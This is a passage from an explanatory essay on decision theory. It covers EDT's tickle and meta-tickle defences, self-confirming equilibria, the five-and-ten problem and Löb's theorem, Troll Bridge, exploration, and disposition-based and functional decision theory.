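The usual reply is the *tickle defence*. If the gene makes people chew by making them want to, an agent can notice that it wants to chew (this is the "tickle"), and it then has the bad news already. Say the agent concludes from its desire, or lack of one, that it has the gene with probability g. The desire screens off the act from the gene, so g is the same whether the agent chews or abstains:

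P(death | chew) = 0.89g + 0.08(1 − g)

P(death | abstain) = 0.99g + 0.11(1 − g).

Chewing lowers the probability of death by 0.03 + 0.07g, which is positive for every value of g. An agent with a strong desire to chew might put g at 0.9, in which case chewing reduces its risk from 90.2% to 80.9%. An agent with no such desire might put g at 0.1, in which case the risk falls from 19.8% to 16.1%. Under EDT, both agents should now chew.

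When the agent learns its own inclination, EDT's advice thus reverses, and the new advice is the same for every agent. In matching boxes, learning its disposition can also reverse the advice, but the new advice varies from agent to agent. The cases differ in their payoffs. Chewing is better with or without the gene, so the value of g doesn't matter, whereas which box is better depends on what the predictor expected. Once the agent's inclination screens off its act, EDT uses the same probabilities for every option, as CDT always does. It then gives the same advice as CDT, which is good in the gum case but bad in matching boxes.

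An evidential theorist therefore faces a dilemma. An agent that ignores what it knows about its own inclinations will take the right-hand box, but it will also give up gum that could save its life. If it uses this knowledge, it will chew the gum, but it will also take the left-hand box if it is disposed to.

Some philosophers doubt that the tickle defence achieves much even for gum. Arif Ahmed, who has defended EDT at length, thinks that people who can feel the tickle are not in a real version of the problem, so their case cannot help us choose between theories. Neal suspects that nearly everyone recommends smoking in the lesion case because they think about what smoking causes, and that the tickle defence is a later attempt to remove causation from their reasoning.

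*Egan and Agents* proposes a different repair. To compare two options, an agent that follows EDT has to treat both as good evidence about the gene. But it will take only one of them, and it already either has the gene or lacks it, so one of the two imagined acts is bound to mislead it. When an agent can see in advance that EDT would mislead it this way, *Egan and Agents* recommends using fictitious conditional probabilities that are the same for every option. Any value works in the gum case, but in matching boxes the agent would have to pick a particular probability that the money is on the right, and values above and below 1/11 give opposite answers.

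### Tentative decisions as evidence

Not everyone can tell what they are inclined to do, but the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent can always use its own beliefs and desires as a substitute for the tickle. He assumed that the gene could make a rational person chew only by giving them beliefs and desires that make chewing the best option, and that the person knows this. Someone who knows their own beliefs and desires then learns nothing more about the gene from the act.

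This is the *meta-tickle defence*. At each stage, the agent makes a tentative decision, treats it as evidence, and reconsiders. Suppose it first decides not to chew gum. This suggests that it lacks the gene, which is good news, but people without the gene are safer if they chew, so it changes its mind. Deciding to chew suggests that it has the gene, but people with the gene are also safer if they chew, so it sticks with that decision, as it would have if it had chosen to chew first. By the same steps, an EDT agent ends up taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Eells accepted this result, but Yudkowsky, who would like a theory that recommends chewing gum and taking one box, does not. He also objects that the agent may have to revise its probabilities sharply at each stage, with no guarantee that the process will stop.

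In matching boxes both options are ratifiable, so the process stops immediately at whichever option it started with. EDT has an advantage over CDT here because it supplies a sensible first decision. An agent that knows nothing about its own disposition starts with right and stays there. But an agent with a known habit of going left has in effect tentatively chosen left before it begins to think, and further thought confirms that choice.

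Brian Skyrms showed, with a model of evidential deliberation, that where deliberation ends can depend on where it starts, even in Newcomb's problem. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) sets out the model's two assumptions. First, as in the causal version of the process, the agent shifts its credences towards the option that currently looks best, here by EDT's standard. Second, the more certain the agent becomes of taking either option, the less evidence its act would provide about the million.

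The *gap* is the probability of the million if the agent takes one box minus its probability if the agent takes both. Taking both boxes brings in an extra $1,000, a thousandth of a million, so EDT favours taking one box only when the gap is above 0.1 percentage points. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is 3.2x(1 − x), where x is the agent's credence in taking both boxes. The gap is then 80 points when the agent is undecided and zero when it is certain of either option. An undecided agent moves towards taking one box until x is about 0.03%, where the gap has shrunk to 0.1 points and the options tie. It stays there, because EDT favours taking both boxes if x falls further and taking one if x rises. But an agent that begins more than 99.97% sure of taking both boxes becomes certain of taking both.

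Huttegger objects that an agent has no reason to stop thinking just because two options tie. Its act is still evidence about the million, so it has more to learn about itself. Huttegger therefore keeps Skyrms's first assumption and replaces the second. In the new model, the gap closes as deliberation continues, however sure the agent is of what it will do, and never reopens once closed. Suppose the gap starts at 80 points and halves with each round of reflection. The agent leans increasingly towards one box until the tenth halving, when the gap falls below 0.1 points. It then reverses direction and eventually becomes certain of taking both boxes. Huttegger finds that this happens from practically every starting point and does not depend on the exact speeds at which the agent's credences change.

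The result does not carry over to matching boxes. It holds in Newcomb's problem because, once the gap has closed, taking both boxes is better however likely the million is. When the gap closes in matching boxes, the agent is left with a single probability that the money is on the right, and going right is better only if that probability exceeds 1/11. An agent that does not know its disposition at the start will lean strongly to the right while the gap is wide, so it will probably learn that it is disposed to go right. But an agent that already knows it is disposed to go left begins with the gap closed and the probability at 5%, which is below 1/11. The gap cannot reopen, so the agent goes left. The model makes EDT independent of the starting point in Newcomb's problem, but CDT was already independent of it there.

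### Slips and hidden influences

These defences assume that an agent can inspect whatever produces its choice. Lewis granted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise people whose choices are partly due to something other than their beliefs and desires, or who cannot quite tell how strong their beliefs and desires are. Huttegger answers that CDT is demanding too, since it requires agents to weigh all the relevant causal hypotheses, and that it is fair to compare the best versions of the two theories.

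Huttegger accepts, however, that a predictor may know things about how an agent chooses that the agent cannot discover by reflection. Such an agent does not expect to act with what Huttegger calls *integrity*, that is, purely on its credences, its utilities and the decision rule it accepts. Its act therefore remains evidence about the prediction no matter how hard it thinks. A weak hidden influence may not matter, because reflection only has to weaken this evidence enough for EDT to recommend taking both boxes, but a strong one can leave the agent taking one box.

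Slips in carrying out a decision can have the same effect. Suppose an agent knows it has decided to chew gum but sometimes fails to carry out its decisions. If its slips are random, they are not evidence about the gene. But suppose people with the gene fail to carry out a decision to chew one time in 1,000, and people without it fail one time in 10. An agent that had put its chance of having the gene at 90% would then have an 18% chance of dying if it failed to chew and an 82% chance if it chewed. Knowing its decision no longer screens off the act from the gene, and by EDT's standards abstaining is again much better than chewing.

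An evidential theorist can reply that nobody can decide to slip. If EDT ranks decisions rather than bodily movements, a slip is not one of the agent's options, so what it would be evidence for is irrelevant. This reply is reasonable, but it also rules out using slips as evidence in matching boxes, where they could have helped. If the predictor foresees slips as reliably as everything else, then even an agent that knows it is disposed to go left should expect to find $100 if it somehow went right, and EDT would value that act at $95. The theorist cannot dismiss the correlation in the gum case, where it makes EDT's advice worse, and then rely on it in matching boxes, where it would make the advice better.

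### Knowing one's own rule

A hidden influence might even work through the agent's decision theory. In the usual smoking case the lesion makes people want to smoke, but in Neal's version it affects how they decide. Everyone in this version wants to smoke but wants much more to avoid cancer. They also know that smokers get cancer more often and that smoking does not cause it, because a trial that randomly assigned people to smoke or not found no difference in cancer rates. Interviews show that smokers and non-smokers have the same beliefs and desires. The remaining explanation is that people with the lesion tend to adopt a rule like CDT, under which they should smoke, and people without it tend to adopt a rule under which they should not.

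Eells and Ahmed both considered and rejected this possibility. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also promote smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation, and CDT and EDT give those people the same advice. Neal replies that we can just as easily imagine a world where everyone has heard of it. Eells argued that a lesion could not change which rule a rational person uses. Neal points out that this assumes nobody has made a mistake about decision theory, and that careful people have made such mistakes for decades in the dispute over Newcomb's problem. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which proposes a rival to both CDT and EDT, also lets the lesion determine which decision procedure an agent runs, since the lesion determines whether the agent likes smoking.

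In Neal's story, the people with the lesion have no desire that sets them apart, so there is no tickle to notice, and EDT seems to recommend not smoking. Neal thinks people should smoke anyway. He compares them to someone who notices that the people she considers rational get cancer more often than those she considers irrational, perhaps because one gene affects both reasoning and health. It would be strange for her to try to avoid cancer by acting in a way she considers irrational.

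Neal leaves open whether an evidential theorist could find a way to recommend smoking. One possibility is to treat the agent's knowledge of its own rule as the tickle. Suppose 90% of people who follow CDT have the lesion and 10% of people who follow EDT do. An agent that knows it follows EDT can put its chance of having the lesion at 10% before it decides. If the lesion affects smoking only through the rule, that chance stays at 10% whether or not the agent smokes, so EDT now recommends smoking.

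Awkwardly for this argument, the 10% figure presumably came from people who followed EDT and abstained. An agent that follows EDT and smokes is unlike them, and perhaps only people with the lesion find the argument convincing. But if so, the agent gets evidence of the lesion when it becomes convinced, not when it lights the cigarette. Smoking is still the better option after that, so the advice stands.

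Yudkowsky's Newcomb's Soda makes the influence harder to detect. In a double-blind trial, each subject has an even chance of drinking Chocolate Soda, which creates a subconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, or Vanilla Soda, which does the same for vanilla. The subject then chooses one of the two ice creams. Everyone who drank Chocolate Soda receives $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. In the past, 90% of people who chose chocolate had drunk Chocolate Soda, and 90% of people who chose vanilla had drunk Vanilla Soda. EDT values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so it recommends chocolate. CDT recommends vanilla because the choice can't change which soda the subject drank.

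EDT also gives conflicting advice at different times. If a subject committed to a flavour before drinking the soda, the commitment would not be evidence about which soda they were going to get. Under EDT, vanilla would then be worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000, so EDT recommends committing to vanilla beforehand. Yet it recommends chocolate if the subject chooses after drinking the soda, even though the payment is the same whenever they decide. Yudkowsky put the problem to four friends, three of whom would take one box in Newcomb's problem, and all four settled on vanilla, though he admits that this is a small sample.

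The ordinary tickle defence fails here because a subject cannot feel the soda's effect, but knowing its own rule could still help. A subject that is sure its rule alone will determine what it eats can conclude that the soda won't affect its choice, so the choice gives it no evidence about which soda it drank. The chance that it drank Chocolate Soda stays at 50%, and vanilla is still worth $1,000 more. Yudkowsky finds the 90% figures believable because people are so good at rationalising whatever they want to do. A subject that suspects itself of rationalising cannot be sure that its rule alone determines its choice, so it still has to treat the choice as evidence.

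In matching boxes, an agent can safely know which rule it follows. An agent that knows only that it follows EDT cannot deduce that it will go left, because EDT recommends left only to agents that already have strong evidence that they are disposed to go left. So it values right at $95 and goes right, and realising that it will do so gives it no reason to change its mind. An agent that follows EDT and goes left also knows that it has a tendency to go left.

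## How can an error about an option never taken survive?

An agent that goes left in matching boxes is right about where the money is, but agents can also get stuck with the worse of two options because they are wrong about the better one. Someone who wrongly believes that a restaurant is terrible won't eat there, so they won't find out that they are wrong. The opposite error is easier to correct, because someone who wrongly believes that a restaurant is excellent will go there and be disappointed.

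### Beliefs that nobody tests

Game theorists call this sort of stable pattern a *self-confirming equilibrium*. As Levine and Fudenberg (1993) defined it in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, each player does what is best given their beliefs about the other players, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. The beliefs can still be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes. A Nash equilibrium is stricter because each player must also be right about what would happen if they alone did something different.

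*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine 2009) gives an example about foreign investment. Two countries each decide whether to grant a foreign investor a monopoly or make it compete. Under a monopoly, a unit of investment is worth 1 to the country and 2 to the investor. Under competition, it is worth 3 to the country and 1 to the investor, so the total is higher. An international agency that wants the largest total nevertheless tells both countries to grant monopolies. Occasionally one government refuses, and the investor puts everything into the other country. The agency's economists see in the record that refusing has always produced 0 while granting a monopoly has produced at least 3, so they recommend keeping the policy. If both countries had refused at the same time, the investor would have invested in both, and each would have produced 4.

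The economists have data on refusals, but only from countries that refused alone. Those cases are a poor guide to what would happen if the policy changed everywhere.

Fudenberg and Levine contrast this with the kind of error the economist Robert Lucas made famous. In peacetime, a dictator takes one of the four units of corn that a peasant grows, and in wartime he takes all four. An economist notices that high taxes bring in four times as much and recommends them in peacetime too. The peasant then stops planting, revenue falls to zero, and the dictator discovers the mistake. Yet Fudenberg and Levine find that errors people act on can cause larger losses than the persistent kind when decision makers are patient.

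Sometimes an agent can discover the error by reasoning, without trying the option. If the agency knew what the investor earns under competition, it could work out that the investor would rather accept competition everywhere than earn nothing. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine built a stricter version of self-confirming equilibrium on this idea, in which players use information about their opponents' payoffs to form beliefs about untried moves. But some agents know everything about their situation and still go wrong because their reasoning about themselves misleads them.

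### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the *five-and-ten problem*, one of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent is a computer program that knows its own source code and the code of its small universe, which pays $5 if the agent takes the five and $10 if it takes the ten.

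Before it acts, the agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

This is less safe than it looks. Nobody would expect a proof that the $5 is better, but "if ... then" means less in formal logic than in ordinary speech. A conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so "If I take the $10, I get nothing" is true of any agent that does not take the $10.

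Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". Proving P would make the agent take the $5, and taking the $5 would make P true. This circle doesn't yet give the agent a proof of P, but a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 does. *Löb's theorem* applies to any formal system strong enough to reason about its own proofs, such as standard arithmetic. If the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. Writing □ for "it is provable that",

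□(□P → P) → □P.

People tend to assume that a trustworthy system could prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for every P. According to Löb's theorem, it can do so only for statements it can prove anyway. In the five-and-ten problem, the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds a proof of P. Since $5 is more than $0, it takes the $5.
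3. The universe pays $5, so the first half of P is true. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own system can prove this by working through the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. The system can then prove L and prove that L is provable, so it can prove P. We are assuming that P is true if it is provable, so P is true. We have shown that if L is provable, then P, which is L itself. So L is provable, and P follows.

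*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists the general rules about provability that this argument needs. Many standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy these rules and become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid Löb's theorem.

Every step of the agent's reasoning is valid, and P is true. The agent's mistake is to use P as a guide to what would happen if it took the $10, even though any agent that takes the $10 receives $10. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof *spurious*. A longer search doesn't help, and an agent that gave up its search early would take the $10 by default.

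Choosing by proof also violates the independence requirement, even in an easy choice between $5 and $10. The theory recommends the $5 to this agent only because the agent takes it. Demski and Garrabrant consider a fairer design, in which the agent acts on the first proof it finds about what both options yield. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the legitimate proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. Rewriting the universe's code in a convoluted way can therefore make the agent take the $5 again, even if the payoffs stay the same.

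People may have equally strange beliefs about options they will not take. Someone who is sure of taking the $10 might think, "I'd have to be blind to take the $5." Demski and Garrabrant point out that this does no harm, because the belief is about the worse option. Such a belief causes trouble only when it is about the better option.

### Taking the option one has ruled out

Empty conditionals can also make an option look too good. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a procedure that checks outcomes from best to worst until it finds an option that provably leads to one. Suppose we use this procedure to advise a program that always outputs "low". The procedure can prove that the program never outputs "medium", so it can also prove that if the program outputs "medium", the best outcome follows. It may then recommend "medium", although "high" is better.

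The procedure does not make this mistake when an agent uses it to choose its own act. If the agent picked an option because of an empty proof, its system would have proved that the agent would not take that option. A system that proves only truths cannot prove this about an option the agent takes. As with the restaurants, excessive optimism about an option leads the agent to take it, which exposes the error.

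A remedy known as the *chicken rule* deliberately uses this. If an agent proves that it will not take an option, it immediately takes that option. An agent whose proof system is consistent never finds such a proof, because taking the option would make the proof's conclusion false. But the agent can't prove that it will never find one. That would require proving that its own system is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't do so.

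This blocks the argument for the $5. At the third step, the system needs to prove that an agent which has proved P won't take the $10. But it now can't rule out that the agent's logic is inconsistent and that the chicken rule makes the agent take the $10. The universe would then pay $10, and P would be false. So the system can no longer prove that if P is provable, then P is true, and Löb's theorem does not apply.

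### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's forum post *Troll Bridge*, which credits the underlying results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem in which this remedy fails. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up with the bridge is worth −10, and wading through the stream instead is worth 0.

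In the first version, the agent crosses only if it has a proof that favours crossing. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and the agent's proof system is inconsistent. Suppose the system can prove "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", and the agent crosses anyway. Then the agent must also have proved that crossing leads to something better. The system has now proved two incompatible results of crossing, so it has proved that the agent does not cross. But it can also prove that the agent does cross, by working through the agent's program. The system is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if "crossing gets −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem it is provable, so the agent wades through the stream.

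In the five-and-ten problem, the chicken rule worked because even an agent with inconsistent logic would get $10 for taking the $10. The rule fails against the troll, who makes the outcome bad exactly when the agent's logic is inconsistent.

The second version concerns an agent that weighs risks and gives a probability of zero to anything its logic refutes. If it gives an option a probability of zero, it takes that option, as under the chicken rule. Otherwise it maximises expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing a probability of zero. Suppose again that the system can prove that crossing gets −10. The agent then prefers the stream, so it could cross only because of the zero-probability rule, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. Löb's theorem completes the argument as before, so the agent becomes certain that crossing would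 end badly.

How bad the explosion is makes no difference. If the loss were only 0.000001, crossing would be worthwhile for any agent that gave itself more than about a one in ten million chance of getting across safely. This agent gives itself no chance, so it still doesn't cross.

Readers of the post disagreed about whether refusing to cross is a mistake. One of them restated the first agent's reasoning in a way that sounds sane. The agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing is a good idea. That would mean it had proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Someone who had read the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge would also be right to expect an explosion. Demski accepts that an agent that insists on proof has good reason to stay off the bridge, since it cannot prove its logic is sound.

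Demski objects to the agent's certainty and to the circular reasoning that produces it. In a comment, he compares the agent to a chess player who sees that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only poor players endanger their queen and that a poor player would bungle the next moves, so they don't move it there. When pressed, Demski conceded that it is often sensible to expect a foolish-looking move to lead to more foolish ones. He still thinks the reasoning fails when the move looks foolish *only* because of the later blunders it supposedly predicts.

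The first agent has a separate reason to stay off the bridge, because it acts only on proof and cannot prove that the bridge is safe. The second agent's refusal is much harder to defend, because that agent was designed to take sensible risks and its only ground for certainty is an argument that assumes it will refuse.

A defender of the second agent could object that the problem is unfair because the troll responds to the agent's reasons as well as its choice, so the problem is not decision-determined in Yudkowsky's sense. But the troll lets sound reasoners cross, and an agent that crossed because it judged the risk worth taking would arrive safely. The conditional "if I cross, the bridge blows up" is true of the second agent only because of how that agent treats the conditional.

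Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion", because a hidden defect (here inconsistency) would both make the agent cross and cause the harm. He has often defended EDT against such cases, but says his defences do not work here. He also claims that the argument applies to any agent that respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one, even if the agent does not know every logical truth. That claim is harder to assess, because Löb's theorem in its usual form concerns everything a system can prove, not what an agent has found so far.

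*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents will keep their properties over time. Löb's theorem causes serious trouble here for agents that must prove their actions meet some standard. Stuart Armstrong noted that agents that reason with probabilities avoid this trouble, and *Understanding Trust* sketches the positive results he did not provide, for agents that maximise expected utility. But an agent with good reason to trust its future self can still misjudge an option it never takes.

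### Options that only a malfunction would lead to

Even without proving anything, an agent can misjudge an option it never takes. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path. A cosmic ray could damage its circuits and make it go right, but it would then be insane, and much else would go wrong. So the agent expects going right to turn out badly, and it goes left. Demski and Garrabrant comment that if the agent always goes left because of this reasoning, it has "gone wrong".

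The following figures are only an illustration. Let the left path be worth $10 and the right path $100, with no predictor involved. There is a one in a million chance that a cosmic ray has struck the agent. A strike always sends the agent right and does $1,000 of damage. Let e be the agent's probability of going right on purpose. Under EDT, going left is worth $10, and going right is worth

V(right) = 100 − 1,000 × P(strike | right), where P(strike | right) = 0.000001 / (0.000001 + e).

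| Chance of going right on purpose | P(strike, given right) | V(right) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | −$900 |
| 1 in a million | 50% | −$400 |
| 100 in a million | 1% | $90.10 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | $99.90 |

EDT recommends going left whenever the agent's chance of going right on purpose is below about ten in a million. An agent with a firm habit of going left is below that threshold, and each time it goes left it has more reason to think its habit is firm. Making cosmic rays rarer would not solve the problem, because the recommendation depends on whether going right is more likely to result from a strike than from a deliberate choice.

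CDT handles this case well. Going right does not cause a strike, so CDT assigns both options the same one-in-a-million chance of a strike, and going right comes out $90 ahead whatever the agent's habits are. An EDT agent could do equally well if it could check its circuits first, because after a clean result its choice would no longer be evidence of damage.

If the agent is completely certain of going left, with no chance of even a strike, EDT can't assign a value to going right, because that act has a probability of zero. Soares and Fallenstein warn against solving this just by adding some uncertainty about the act. The calculation then has an answer, but the answer may depend on whatever accident would have made the agent act out of character. Uncertainty about the situation doesn't help much either. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem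 can still find a spurious proof about what happens in that problem.

### Learning by trying

The obvious remedy is to try the neglected option. Under *epsilon-exploration*, an agent takes each option at random with some small probability. If the agent in the illustration went right at random once in every thousand trips, strikes would account for only about 0.1% of its trips to the right. EDT would then value going right at about $99, and the agent would start going right by habit. It would still explore the left path, and if it did so once in every thousand trips, the average cost would be about nine cents a trip. That cost is small, but exploring could be disastrous if one of the options were fatal.

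The agent must also be unable to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest the agent take a different option whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do, a looser version of the chicken rule.

People who are patient enough will sometimes explore voluntarily, but they may not test everything. Fudenberg and Levine's *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003) illustrates this with the Code of Hammurabi, under which a person accused of a crime had to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house. If he survived, the accuser was put to death and the accused took the accuser's house. The law seems to be based on a belief that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent.

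If the lawgiver had claimed instead that lightning strikes criminals, the belief would not have lasted. Patient young people would have committed a few crimes to test it and learned that lightning strikes the innocent just as often. The belief about the river is harder to test. Young criminals soon learn that accusers report them and that punishment follows, so most people stop committing crimes. An accuser could learn the truth about the river only by blaming an innocent person. But in Fudenberg and Levine's model, accusers can act only after a crime, and crimes are now rare, so an accuser would be risking death for knowledge that would seldom be useful. Patient learners therefore correct false beliefs about what happens after one departure from normal behaviour, but they can keep false beliefs about what happens after two.

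Exploration can also mislead, because it shows what happens when an agent does something *unexpectedly*. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's code. If the agent steals only rarely and at random, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may forgive it, so stealing looks profitable, even though nobody would hire an agent that stole routinely.

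In matching boxes, exploration can support the mistake. Suppose the predictor can detect the agent's disposition but not its random explorations. An agent disposed to go left will then average only $5 when it explores the right box, compared with its usual $9.50 on the left. The more it explores, the stronger its evidence for going left, as long as its disposition doesn't change. The agency's economists had the same trouble with countries that refused monopolies on their own.

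Exploring doesn't help at Troll Bridge either, because the troll can count exploration as a dumb reason to cross, and the Löbian argument then works as before. Demski describes a learning agent that explores and reasons about logic. It might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 on each trip, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. Demski's post leaves out the derivation for this agent. A simpler learner that ignores logic can do better. If it starts out confident that crossing is a good idea, it crosses, gets its reward and keeps crossing.

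### Hypotheses that keep their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer 2023) makes testing neglected options a requirement of rationality. Its agent faces an endless series of decision problems. Each time, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended option and an estimate of the reward that option will bring.

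The standard requires, first, that the agent's estimates not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects, the agent must test it repeatedly by doing what it recommends. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the total reward from these tests falls further and further below the total the hypothesis predicted.

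In the five-and-ten problem, with $10 counting as a reward of 1, this standard rules out a lasting preference for the $5. An agent that always takes the $5 can expect no more than 0.5 without overestimating. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1" predicts a higher reward, so the agent has to test it, and in every test it gets exactly 1. It therefore has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis and must raise its estimate to 1. Since it may not overestimate, it must also earn 1 on average, which means taking the $10 almost every time. The agent can't reject the hypothesis because of a proof that the $10 would have brought nothing, since only rewards it actually receives count.

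The same approach works for problems that are contradictory for an agent that knows its own choice in advance. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a safe option worth 0.5 and a second option worth 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe one, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew it would choose the safe option would want the second, and vice versa. An agent that meets their standard learns that the second option is worth nothing whenever the agent chooses it, and settles on the safe one.

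Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent can meet the standard by holding an auction. Hypotheses bid for control of each decision, and the winner pays the reward it promised and collects the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose their money, but each one receives a small allowance, so even one with a bad record can eventually bid again. The agent needs more computing power than any of the hypotheses it considers. The guarantees also hold only in the long run, so they give no guidance the first time an agent meets a problem. The agent aims only at the reward from its present decision and ignores the effect on later ones.

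The standard can also allow more than one way of behaving. When two such agents play a game against each other, they can settle into almost any pattern that gives each of them more than it could guarantee by its own choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, they may learn to cooperate, or end up barely better off than if both betrayed. The standard also permits going left in matching boxes if the predictor responds to the agent's habit and cannot foresee when the agent will test going right. When the agent tests the hypothesis that going right pays $95, it gets only $5 on average, so the hypothesis fails and the agent can keep going left.

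## Does choosing the best disposition solve the problem?

An agent in matching boxes does best if it is disposed to go right. CDT, EDT and Gallow's rule can still recommend left to an agent with the wrong disposition, because they evaluate its act after the predictor has responded to that disposition. An alternative is to evaluate dispositions first and count an act as rational if the best disposition would lead to it. The philosopher David Gauthier defended a view of this kind.

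A disposition to go right earns $95 on average, and a disposition to go left earns $9.50. These averages don't depend on the agent's own disposition, so an agent that has gone left a thousand times should go right, just as a newcomer should.

This works only if the agent compares the dispositions from a time before the money is placed. Once the money is in place, changing its disposition can't move it. So if the agent asks which disposition to acquire now, and expects to find $10 on the left, it should stay disposed to go left, and the self-justifying mistake returns.

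Justin Fisher tries to repair Gauthier's view in *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*. He evaluates dispositions at a "critical point", the last natural opportunity for the agent's dispositions to form before the choice. In matching boxes this point comes before the prediction, so the disposition to go right is best for everyone. Fisher does not think intuitions about cases strongly favor either his theory or CDT, but he argues that his theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality.

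Yudkowsky has objected that the critical point may come too late. A predictor could have studied the state of the universe a billion years ago and filled the boxes then, before the agent had any dispositions. At the critical point, acquiring a disposition to go right would again not change where the money is. If we judge dispositions by their causal effects, an agent that expected to turn out left-going would have a reason to become left-going.

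Yudkowsky also sees a regress in Fisher's approach. An agent who selects the best disposition must use some procedure to select it, and we can ask what makes that procedure right. If we judge acts by dispositions, perhaps we should judge dispositions by a further disposition to select dispositions, and so on. Even if a disposition to select dispositions is just another disposition, so that there is only one level, we still need a standard for ranking dispositions at that level. If the standard is CDT, the approach has CDT's faults too, as in the case of the ancient prediction. If it is something better, the agent could apply it directly to its act without considering dispositions.

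### Gloria

Yudkowsky skips this step with an imaginary agent called Gloria. She handles only decision-determined problems, where each kind of decision has the same expected results for every agent. She knows these results and makes the kind of decision with the highest expected utility. In matching boxes, she compares $9.50 with $95 and goes right.

Gloria doesn't need to resolve anything in advance. Yudkowsky contrasts her with Reena, who follows CDT but can make resolutions that she is certain to keep. If Reena knows she will face a decision-determined problem but doesn't know which one, she does best to resolve to do whatever Gloria would do. An agent that follows CDT and plans ahead therefore has a reason to become an agent that chooses as Gloria does.

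Gloria satisfies the independence requirement by definition, since every agent with the same values gets the same table of results. But this works only if the problem is decision-determined and Gloria knows the table. Even Newcomb's problem, as Nozick first published it, is not decision-determined, because he specified in a footnote that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. An agent that takes only the opaque box because of a coin toss therefore does worse than one that does so after thinking.

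### Functional decision theory

*Functional decision theory* (FDT) is meant to handle more cases. An agent that follows it treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain the idea in *Functional Decision Theory* with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one displays 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, we can be fairly sure the other will too, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say the two displays *subjunctively depend* on the same function. An agent's choice and a prediction based on an accurate model of the agent are related in the same way.

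They apply this to a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her perfect psychological twin. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An agent who follows CDT defects because this pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does. An agent who follows FDT reasons that her twin is running the same function, so either both will cooperate or both will defect, and she cooperates.

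In matching boxes, if the agent supposes that the function outputs "right", it must also suppose that the predictor's model very probably does too. The agent therefore gets the same two figures as Gloria and goes right. A long record of going left makes no difference, because the record is evidence about what the function outputs, and the agent varies that output when it compares its options. The chewing-gum gene contains no model of anybody's reasoning, so an agent that follows FDT gives itself the same chance of having the gene whether it chews or not, and it chews. FDT thus recommends both taking one box and chewing gum, the combination Yudkowsky wanted.

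### After the rescue

Derek Parfit's case of a man stranded in the desert shows the appeal of these theories. A driver leaves him there because the driver can tell that he won't pay for the rescue once he is home. In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs the driver $20 and the reward would be $100. Once the man is home, paying gains him nothing, so CDT recommends against it. EDT does too, because he already knows he is safe and paying would bring him no further good news. FDT recommends paying, because a man whose decision procedure outputs "refuse" will probably still be in the desert.

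The driver need not be a good judge of character for this to matter. Suppose that the man values his rescue at $1,000,000 and that the driver reads him correctly with probability a. Then

value of a disposition to pay = a × $999,900

value of a disposition to refuse = (1 − a) × $1,000,000.

Paying is better whenever a is above about 50.0025%, so the driver has only to do slightly better than a coin toss.

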